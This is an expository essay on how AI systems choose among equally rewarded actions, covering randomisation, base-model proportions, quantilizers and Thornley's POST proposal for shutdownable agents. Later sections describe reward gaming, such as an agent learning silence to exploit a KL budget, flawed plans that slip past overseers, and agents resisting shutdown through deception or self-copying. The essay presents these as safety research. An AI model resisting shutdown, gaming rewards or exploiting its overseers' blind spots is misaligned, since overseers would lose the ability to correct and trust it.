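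Fixed behaviour is also easier to discover. A developer can find out what a deterministic system does in a given situation by running it once. If the system chooses evenly among four answers, the developer needs more than eight runs on average to see them all.

These benefits depend on the rule being stable and known. Always choosing the top-scoring action may not be stable, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the choice, and people may try to exploit a known rule. An explicit rule such as "take the first acceptable option in alphabetical order" at least prevents small score changes from switching the choice, as long as the set of acceptable options stays the same.

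### Breaking ties with secondary criteria

Alphabetical order is a last resort, because most supposed ties can be broken in a better way. Zollman quotes Montaigne's opinion that any two things we encounter differ in some way, however small, that tempts us toward one of them. That may go too far, but a pass-or-fail reward ignores many differences between actions, and those differences often matter to someone.

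Reversibility is a good candidate for a secondary criterion. If the system has misjudged what the user wants, an action that is easy to undo does less harm. Ullmann-Margalit observes in *Opting*, an essay on life-changing decisions, that we can reverse many of our deeds in an ordinary sense, by returning, retreating or compensating, though this takes some time, money or effort. Reversibility therefore comes in degrees, and a system can compare actions by how much it would take to go back. Ease of checking is another candidate. When two software patches pass the same tests and one changes five lines and the other five hundred, a reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake in the shorter one.

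Suppose restaurants A and D let diners cancel for free, B keeps a deposit, and C requires payment in advance. The system prefers reversible choices, so it rules out B and C. If A posts its opening hours online and the user would have to phone D, A is easier to check, so the system picks A. It gives a reason at each step, and neither reason depends on how often A appeared in the training data.

One can build such a criterion into the reward. Let S(a) be a score between 0 and 1 for reversibility, and replace R(a) with:

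R(a) + ε · S(a)

If R is always 0 or 1, any positive ε below 1 keeps every acceptable action ahead of every unacceptable one while ranking the acceptable ones by S. With finer-grained rewards, a small ε may not outweigh a trivial difference, such as 0.801 against 0.800. A designer can then choose the most reversible action among those within some margin δ of the top score, which gives up at most δ of reward per choice. Because this rule compares every action with the same top score, it gives a definite answer even when A nearly ties with B and B nearly ties with C, but A does not nearly tie with C.

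Secondary criteria can also reduce the crowding that a single choice causes. A rule of recommending the nearest acceptable restaurant always gives the same answer in the same situation, but users on different streets get different answers. But secondary criteria have their own biases. For example, a preference for answers that are easy to check may favour familiar answers over original ones.

### Whether a tie-breaking rule needs a reason

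Sometimes no criterion distinguishes the options, as in Ullmann-Margalit's example of a bowl of apparently identical sweets from which you may take only one. If choosing means choosing for a reason, and reasons presuppose preferences, then nobody can choose a sweet. She quotes Leibniz: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". She answers that people can still pick one, and that picking need not be trivial, because the symmetry of the preferences defines it, whatever the stakes.

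The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a hungry animal that stands midway between two equal haystacks and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) lists similar cases, including Buridan's own example of two equally long roads and Nicholas Rescher's example of two fresh dollar bills. Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, argues that it is reasonable to take an option without a sufficient reason for taking that one in particular. The ass has an excellent reason to eat some hay, which justifies choosing either haystack.

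Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, holds that when reasons run out, a causal process unrelated to reasons has to settle the matter, and that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. This suggests a reply to the argument that a system which always picks A must rely on something irrelevant, such as alphabetical order. Alphabetical order has no bearing on which dinner is better, but anyone can apply it and get the same result, which matters for coordination. Similarly, drivers in a country need a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they don't need a reason for that side to be the left.

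Others think that a coin should settle ties. Stoeltzner (2001), in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*, describes the philosopher Otto Neurath's 1913 argument that when alternatives are equally rational, the only rational strategy is to let an "auxiliary motive" decide, ultimately by tossing a coin. Zollman, following Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, objects that a coin does not remove the symmetry. Coins can have any bias, so a person with two equally good options also has infinitely many equally good lotteries between them, and must still pick one. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, replies that leaving the decision to a coin has a psychological benefit for people that other tie-breakers lack. This is not an obvious reason to build randomness into software.

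Randomising between options that nobody can rank may do harm. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who systematically does this can lose money through a chain of decisions, and that deliberately selecting one option avoids the loss. Suppose a diner cannot rank a voucher for restaurant A against a voucher for restaurant B, and adding a free coffee to A's voucher does not make it better than B's. She holds A's voucher with the coffee. Someone offers to swap it for B's, and she tosses a coin to decide. If she accepts, he offers to swap B's voucher for A's without the coffee, and she tosses again. One time in four she accepts both swaps and ends up with her original voucher minus the coffee. She would have avoided this by swapping only when she preferred the new voucher. *Randomization vs. Selection* also finds that randomising between exactly equal options causes no loss.

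### When randomising does better

The argument from averages fails when a policy's result is not the average of its actions' results, weighted by their probabilities. Games against an opponent are the best-known case. In Icard's example of a penalty kick, the kicker wants to shoot to the side where the goalkeeper isn't going. If the goalkeeper can predict which side a kicker has settled on, settling on either side fails every time, while choosing by a fair coin toss succeeds half the time. If the goalkeeper can't predict this, randomizing has no advantage, and a kicker who thinks the goalkeeper is slightly more likely to dive left should shoot right.

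Imprecise beliefs can also be a reason to toss a coin. Suppose the system knows only that the user's favourite is A with some probability between 0.2 and 0.7, and is otherwise B. Naming A guarantees a success rate of 0.2, and naming B guarantees 0.3. A fair coin guarantees 0.5 whatever the true probability is, so it is the best policy under a rule that maximises the worst expected result. Zollman finds that, awkwardly, a decision-maker following such a rule would prefer not to learn how the coin landed. Once it has selected A, the guarantee falls back to 0.2, and she would like to toss again.

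A limit on average behaviour is another exception. Suppose a chatbot sends diners to restaurant A, worth 1 per diner, or restaurant B, worth 0.8, but A can take at most 60% of them. Always naming A would break the limit. Naming A 60% of the time and B the rest averages 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an even split and 0.8 for always naming B. Because the problem is linear, some best policy for a single repeated choice with k such limits mixes at most k + 1 actions. A chatbot that kept count could do equally well without choosing at random, by sending six of every ten diners to A in a fixed order.

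Keeping count requires memory, and forgetfulness provides the most instructive exception. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is:

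(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3, where the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. The formula contains p² because the driver uses the same probability at both exits, so the payoff is not an average of the two fixed rules' payoffs, 0 and 1. Tossing a coin once in the bar and following the result at both exits would give such an average, so it could not earn more than 1.

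Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan once he reaches an exit. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3, he will pass the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on reaching an exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he then recalculates the best probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, he gets 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. If the driver controls only his present action and will keep to 2/3 at the other exit, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4. Both come to 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

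The driver's two actions are therefore equally good when he acts, yet a fixed rule for choosing between them would lower his payoff from 4/3 to 1 or 0. A fixed rule loses nothing only if following it here does not change the results of following it elsewhere.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that this kind of forgetting is necessary for the result. If a decision-maker facing a finite problem can always tell apart any two points on the same path, then for every way of randomising there is a fixed plan that does at least as well, even if the decision-maker forgets facts they once knew.

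Icard argues that memory limits make randomising useful in a fairly wide range of cases. In one of his examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs. Each sign has a one-in-ten chance of a police officer, who fines drivers 20 for not stopping, while stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. Always stopping costs 28.1. A driver with no memory can reduce the expected cost to 27.4 by skipping each sign with probability 0.1. A driver who can count does best by skipping exactly three signs, for an expected cost of 27.1.

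Randomizing helps more in a guessing task. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and a machine with only two memory states must guess which. The best deterministic machine guesses 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on, so in the long run it almost always guesses 90%. After 500 tosses it is hardly better than chance. A machine that switches back to guessing 99% with probability 0.03 after each head is right at least 77% of the time.

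Language models can have memory within a conversation and still be in the absent-minded driver's position across conversations. Isbell's interpretation, which Piccione and Rubinstein report, replaces the forgetful driver with an organisation of many agents who share goals and instructions but cannot communicate. Copies of a chatbot answering different users at the same moment fit this description. Suppose two users want dinner and four restaurants, A to D, have one free table each. Always naming A seats one user. Choosing evenly among the four seats 1.75 on average, because both users are sent to the same restaurant only a quarter of the time. Sending one user to A and the other to B would seat both, but the copies can do this only if they have some information that tells the users apart.

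## The case for keeping the proportions of a trusted distribution

An even spread and an alphabetical rule both ignore the probabilities that the base model gave to the acceptable actions, which may contain useful information. On a third view, training should therefore remove the unacceptable actions and keep the others in their original proportions.

### Fine-tuning as updating a prior

In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, updates a prior. The prior is the base model, written π₀, and the evidence here is that the output must be acceptable. If b(a) is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, the updated policy is:

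π*(a) = π₀(a) · b(a) / Z

Z is the total of π₀(a) · b(a) over all outputs, which is 0.90 for the dinner request. In the resulting filtered model, A to D are in the ratio 70:20:8:2. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Replies that contain a curse get a probability of zero, and the original probability of every other reply is divided by Z.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to keep the proportions. Evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it fits one better than the other. A and D both pass the test, so passing doesn't favor either one. The base model makes A 35 times as likely as D, and an even spread would erase that difference without any new information about the two restaurants.

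The strength of this argument depends on what the prior contains that the test leaves out, which for written text is a great deal. Suppose an automatic checker passes any reply that names an open restaurant. "Try A" passes, and so does "Try A" followed by any ten random tokens. Choosing evenly among all passing replies would almost always produce nonsense. The filtered model would rarely do so, because the base model gives nonsense replies very little probability.

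Korbak and colleagues also like that this view separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. One way to sample is to draw from the base model until an output passes. This takes about 1.1 draws per dinner suggestion, but about a million if only one output in a million passes, so developers usually train a model to approximate the target. One way to do this is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Another is Generative Distributional Control, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but gets comparable results. Korbak and colleagues infer that the standard recipe works because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward.

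The prior need not be raw internet text either. Korbak (2024) reports in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in fine-tuning.

### Whether a perfect reward would justify one answer

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a language model should not produce only the best output, even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly and one output really was the best. They see a language model as a generative model, which should produce varied samples, rather than as a policy in the usual sense, which should choose the best action.

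One reader objected that producing the best output would surely be good if we could always predict it. A weather forecaster should give probabilities because nobody can predict the weather exactly. But someone who wants the shortest path through a maze is better off with that path than with a random choice among the ten shortest.

In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede that, in translation or summarisation, one can argue that only the single best output matters. They still see two benefits in keeping a full distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and it often leads to a better final answer, because the most likely output is frequently poor. For example, one technique samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Another samples several translations and picks the one that agrees best with the rest. Both techniques need varied samples, but they give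 the user one selected answer, so they do not support giving users random answers.

The claim is more convincing for stories than for mazes, since a child who asks for a story every night does not want the same one every time, even if it is the best. But a perfect reward for the whole series of stories would include the value of variety, as it would for the man who varies his breakfast.

Keeping the proportions in an exact tie can be justified without this stronger claim, because the filtered model already earns the highest possible reward and the prior only determines which of the equally good policies is used. When the rewards differ, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the prior by accepting a lower reward, and the maze objection applies.

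### When people disagree

Sometimes a trusted distribution comes from people instead of a base model, and people often disagree about which output is better. Korbak and colleagues note that in two well-known projects, raters who compared model outputs agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. If 80% of users prefer restaurant A and 20% prefer B, should a chatbot name A 80% of the time?

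If each user asks separately and wants their own favourite, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Users who prefer A get it | Users who prefer B get it | All users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Name A 80% of the time, B 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Name each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask first | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Answering in the same 80/20 proportions as users' preferences is probability matching. It gives fewer users their favourite than always naming A, and it still treats the two groups unequally, because users in the minority are much less likely to get theirs. Asking users which they prefer is better than matching, always naming A, or splitting evenly.

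Proportions make more sense when one choice binds everyone. If ten friends eat together every Friday, and eight prefer A while two prefer B, choosing A with probability 0.8 is the same as drawing one friend's name at random and letting that friend decide. Each friend has an equal chance of deciding, and the two who prefer B get their way about one Friday in five.

Keeping the proportions also makes sense when the answer is supposed to describe a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a group if it is as likely to give each answer as the group is. The paper recommends such models for simulating populations, trying out survey questions and studying culture. It contrasts them with *Overton-pluralistic* models, which present all the reasonable answers (A to D in the dinner example), and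 *steerably pluralistic* models, which adopt a particular perspective on request, such as that of a user who dislikes crowds.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of matching a population. A model that does so will often express common opinions even if they are harmful, although one could filter out the unreasonable ones first. Someone has to choose the population, and it is unclear whose answers a general chatbot should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer. Random variation is also unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

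Their measurements also give a reason not to treat a base model as a stand-in for people. They compared five base models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with human answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The base models' distances from US respondents ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.26 for Japanese respondents. Alignment training made the match with US respondents worse.

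Later work has tended to treat distributional pluralism as a tool for particular purposes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) classes it as a descriptive approach. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the widely used tests of it are two benchmarks built from opinion surveys, which fits its role in reproducing known opinions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier call to move from distributional to Overton pluralism, and describes how to train a small model to give several perspectives in one reply. For organisations, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) prefers steerable pluralism, because a company wants a model to follow its own policy rather than an average of everyone's. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating whether the standard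 is the judgments of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that models should match the proportions of people's preferences, and that the usual KL penalty prevents this. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It usually assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is:

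exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is slightly higher, and a system that simply maximises reward will always choose A. The preferences of the other 49% have no effect on its behaviour. Xiao and colleagues want the system to choose A 51% of the time, but only on questions of opinion or taste, not those with one correct answer.

They work out which bonus produces this result. Suppose training maximises Σ π(a) · [R(a) + g(π(a))], where g is a bonus that depends on an output's probability. At the best policy, shifting a little probability between outputs cannot help, so this quantity must be the same for every output with probability p:

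R(a) + g(p) + p · g′(p)

Matching preferences requires R(a) to equal log p plus a constant. The derivative of p · g(p) must therefore equal −log p plus a constant, which gives:

p · g(p) = −p · log p + C₁ · p + C₂

Summed over all outputs, the first term is the entropy and the other two are constants, so the right bonus is entropy at a temperature of exactly 1.

A KL penalty gives a different result because it combines people's odds with the base model's. Suppose people prefer A to B by 80% to 20%, or 4 to 1, and the base model favours A by 3.5 to 1. With β = 1, the two odds are multiplied, so the trained policy favours A by 14 to 1, or about 93% to 7%. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 3.7 million to 1. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case *preference collapse*. It happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

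If people split evenly between restaurants A and B, the KL-regularised policy still recommends A 78% of the time, whereas preference matching recommends each half the time. But if the split arises because half the users strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the system should ask the user which they prefer.

When Xiao and colleagues dropped the reference and trained a small language model with the entropy bonus alone, the model had difficulty producing natural sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They suggest that the cause is the large number of possible nonsense replies. Their solution was to match preferences only among meaningful replies and heavily penalise the rest. Compared with standard training, this reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 41% for the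 small model and 29% for a larger one. Deciding which replies are meaningful requires a standard of normal text, and a base model is the obvious source. The two approaches can therefore be combined, with the base model used to rule out nonsense and people's preferences used to set the proportions among the remaining replies.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to use a trusted distribution when rewards are unreliable. A system that maximises a flawed estimate of value may find an action that scores very well but does great harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal even if it causes a crash.

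Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, works as follows:

1. Take a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by estimated value.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their trusted probabilities add up to a fraction q, counting only part of the last action if necessary.
4. Choose at random among the kept actions, in proportion to the probability that each contributed.

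Suppose the estimated values are 0.9 for D, 0.8 for C, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0 for E, and q is 0.25. The base model's probabilities for D and C add up to 0.09, so B contributes the other 0.16 needed to reach 0.25. Dividing these shares by 0.25 gives D a probability of 7.2%, C 28.8% and B 64%, whereas a maximiser would always name D.

When actions tie at the cut-off, the result depends on how the quantilizer handles the tie. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in allowing any order among tied actions. If A to D all score 1 and q is 0.5, the system always names A when A is put first, but only 46% of the time when A is put last. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the probability among actions tied at the cut-off in proportion to the trusted distribution. Under that rule, any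 q up to 0.90 gives exactly 70:20:8:2, so the filtered model is a special case of a quantilizer.

The appeal of the method is a limit on harm. Write D(a) for an action's trusted probability and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action kept whole has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action kept in part has less than that, and a discarded action has zero. So in every case:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives:

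Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the errors in the estimated values. If the trusted distribution leads to a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000, while a maximiser might do so every time.

Carey explains in *when to use quantilization* (2019) why no other method offers a better trade-off between estimated value and protection from hidden harm. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden harm might be in that action, and expected harm would then be t times as high. The only protection is to cap this ratio for every action. Given a cap of 1/q, quantilization gets the most estimated value by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until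 the probability runs out.

### Which way of breaking ties limits hidden harm

The same reasoning gives a new argument about exact ties. Suppose one of the open restaurants has a problem the reward doesn't measure, such as poor hygiene, and expected harm under the base model is known to be low. In the worst case, a policy multiplies that harm by the largest ratio of its probability of choosing a restaurant to the base model's probability of choosing the same one.

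| Policy | Largest ratio to the base probability | Restaurant with that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base proportions, E removed | 1.11 | A to D equally |
| Single choice of A | 1.59 | A |
| Even spread | 13.9 | D |

No policy that names only open restaurants can keep its largest ratio to the base model's probabilities below 1.11. The policy's probabilities for A to D must add up to 1, while the base model's add up to 0.90, so at least one ratio must be 1/0.90 or more. The ratios all equal 1/0.90 only if the policy keeps the base proportions.

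This result is a counterpart to Lochab and colleagues' theorem that an even spread does best when an adversary disables a fixed number of options. The two results assume different things about what may go wrong. The base proportions are safer if people rarely recommend D because they have had bad meals there. But if D is merely new, its low probability is not evidence of harm, and the factor of 13.9 is no cause for concern.

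The limit on hidden harm becomes weak when acceptable outputs are rare. If only one in a million base outputs solves a hard problem, filtering for solutions can make hidden harm up to a million times more likely.

### When the limit on harm fails

MIRI notes that quantilization depends heavily on the trusted distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a problem because quantilizing separately at each of n steps can raise the probability of a particular sequence of actions by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ, which is about a million when q = 0.5 and n = 20. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

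Carey shows that the guarantee also fails if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose that under the trusted distribution, one action in a hundred has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and all the others have a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is slightly positive, so the distribution seems safe. But a quantilizer that discards the beneficial action causes a harm of 10 every time, and larger numbers would make the loss arbitrarily large. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

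He also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than reward maximisers on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

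A language model could supply the trusted distribution, an idea Adam Jermyn discusses in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). The quantilizer would draw many outputs from the model and return the best. With a q of 0.01, each answer takes roughly 100 draws, which is a lot of computation for a modest gain. Jermyn also thinks that any gain in power comes with a matching loss of safety, because more unusual outputs are harder to trust. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from.

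Even a limited risk may be too high. A chatbot that caused serious harm in one conversation in 10,000 would do so 100 times a day if it had a million conversations daily. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that training for average reward controls rare disasters poorly. Their method addresses them more directly by letting developers specify improvements at chosen points of the reward distribution, including its worst end.

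### Taylor's entropy proposal and Christiano's replies

Taylor also considered an overseer who scores an AI system's plans but cannot always recognise a bad one. Many plans may get the top score, and the system is free to pick any of them. If some have flaws the overseer misses, the system may produce only those and still get the top score.

She proposed adding an entropy term and a reference distribution to the overseer's evaluation so that it has a single best solution. In effect, this is the KL-regularised objective with the overseer's score as the reward. The best policy then has to produce every top-scoring plan, in the proportions set by the reference distribution. A system that produced only flawed plans would score lower for leaving out the sound ones.

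A related result suggests that this could help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent explores every state, then chooses at random, with equal probability, among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 100 states pass and two of them have false rewards, the agent has a 2% chance of choosing one of those two. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward may well end up in one of them.

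Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the proposal would work. One of his objections was that the overseer cannot measure the relevant entropy. Rewarding variety requires an estimate of how likely the system was to produce each plan. A second model trained to make these estimates would have the same difficulty as the overseer in telling good plans from bad. If the system produced only flawed plans, the second model could not penalise them without also penalising the sound plans that look just like them.

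Taylor answered that a system could produce its output one bit at a time, along with the probability of each bit, which makes the entropy easy to estimate. Christiano replied that this fails if the system makes other random choices before producing its output. One can calculate the probability of the output together with those choices, but their combined entropy may be far greater than that of the output alone. A system could then get the bonus by making random choices that don't affect its plan. Taylor suggested penalising the leftover randomness, but was unsure whether this would be practical for complex systems.

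Christiano's other objection, which applies even if training finds the exact optimum, is that flawed plans may outnumber sound ones. A sound plan may have to get every step right, whereas a plan with a subtle error in one step may leave the other steps free to vary. If 10 sound plans and 990 flawed ones all get the top score, an AI that chooses evenly among them will pick a flawed plan 99% of the time. Taylor agreed that one would have to set up the problem so that the resulting distribution was desirable.

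If a trusted reference gave the sound plans a total probability of 9% and the flawed ones 1%, keeping its proportions would produce a flawed plan only 10% of the time. Whether the solution is good depends on the reference, because the entropy term only makes the solution unique.

### How far to trust the reference

A reference that deserves this much trust is hard to find. The base model may give A 0.63 because many people have eaten well there, or only because many web pages mention it. If chatbots send most diners to A, and those diners write about it online, later base models may favour A even more. Human raters do not remove the problem, because the raters in most such projects have come from only a few parts of the world, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

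An imitation of a trustworthy source can also fail in ways that the source would not. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a base model trained to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that those people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. An optimiser can then select such an action while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator tiny, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

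They prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy that earns nearly the maximum possible reward has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The limit on that divergence depends on how simply the goal, the event and a quantity related to the history so far can be described, not on how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

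Switching to an unlikely pattern of behaviour adds a lot of divergence from the imitator. But after the switch, the imitator predicts that the pattern will continue, so continuing it adds almost none.

Cohen and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's part and served as the reference. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. It used much of this budget early in the conversation to switch to silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently enough for the agent to settle on silence.

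A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,026 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make silence less common.

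This is a serious objection to relying on a KL penalty to restrain a powerful optimiser. It matters less for breaking ties on easy requests. Filtering out the closed restaurant produces a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats from the base model, because 90% of the base model's suggestions were already acceptable. When one output in a million passes, the divergence is 13.8 nats, which exceeds the smaller KL budget in the experiment. The limits on harm for quantilizers and filtered models have a similar weakness, because they are multiples of the imitator's rate of harmful actions, which may be higher than the rate among the people it imitates.

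Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted people. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help the rest of the time. If one of the models is correct, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that such a system might be less capable than one free to act in ways no person would.

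## The case for random choice as a sign of having no preference

The arguments so far apply to any tie, whether trivial or dangerous. The fourth position is that an AI agent should choose randomly only where a settled preference could do harm. The main example is a preference about its own shutdown. An agent that prefers to keep running might deceive its users or copy itself to another server so that nobody can switch it off. An agent that prefers to stop might misbehave to get itself shut down.

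Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. He describes this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. Indifference to running time is much simpler, so he expects it to be easier to train. He mostly discusses an agent that cares only about making paperclips, to show that the method does not depend on good goals.

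### Random between lengths, fixed within each length

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A *trajectory* is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

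The resulting policy makes some choices at random and fixes others. Suppose an agent that arranges dinners can run for ten or twenty minutes. In ten minutes it can name a restaurant, and in twenty it can also reserve a table.

| Length of run | What the agent does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Names an open restaurant | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes | Names E, which is closed | 0 |
| 20 minutes | Names an open restaurant and reserves a table | 0.5 |
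| 20 minutes | Names E and fails to get a table | 0 |

POST does not require the agent to vary its choice among A to D. An agent that always named A would satisfy POST, as long as it chose at random between the two lengths.

An exact tie between short and long runs would not be enough. If the two runs had equal scores, a slightly better dinner at the end of the longer one would break the tie and give the agent a reason to keep running. Thornley instead wants the relation that seems to hold between Raz's two careers, where a small improvement to one doesn't make it the better choice. But for the agent, no improvement to a run of one length, however large, may make it preferable to a run of another length.

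Such preferences can lead to losses, as when the diner tossed a coin over restaurant vouchers and lost her free coffee. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid these losses by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on past ones. Thornley answers that a designer only needs this behaviour to be possible.

### From random choice to refusing to pay

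Thornley argues that an agent trained this way need not resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world never knows for certain when it will stop. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, it has some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. It is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one of them.

Thornley predicts which lottery the agent will prefer by adding the principle that an agent with no preference among several outcomes would rather not pay to make some of them more likely. If an ice cream shop gives you a free flavour chosen by the spin of a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you will refuse an offer to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley also expects agents to learn this in training. An agent sent to fetch coffee would waste the user's money if it bribed the barista to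 hand over the right-hand cup instead of an identical left-hand one, so training would discourage the bribe.

In his main example, the paperclip agent can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

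An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST and Thornley's principle compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, so the agent always allows it. Thornley proves more generally that such an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths, a result he calls *Neutrality*. Training an agent to choose randomly when outcomes are certain is thus supposed to make it choose consistently when they are uncertain later.

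Comparing options one case at a time can be a mistake. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you will wish you had kept the money. Paying still makes sense, because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas his agent has no preference between making one paperclip in a short run and two in a long one. The argument depends on training having removed that preference.

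The argument also depends on resistance using up resources that the agent could put toward its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power. One exception is accidental resistance, as when the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the off switch without meaning to disable it. With several independent off switches, such an accident would be unlikely to prevent shutdown.

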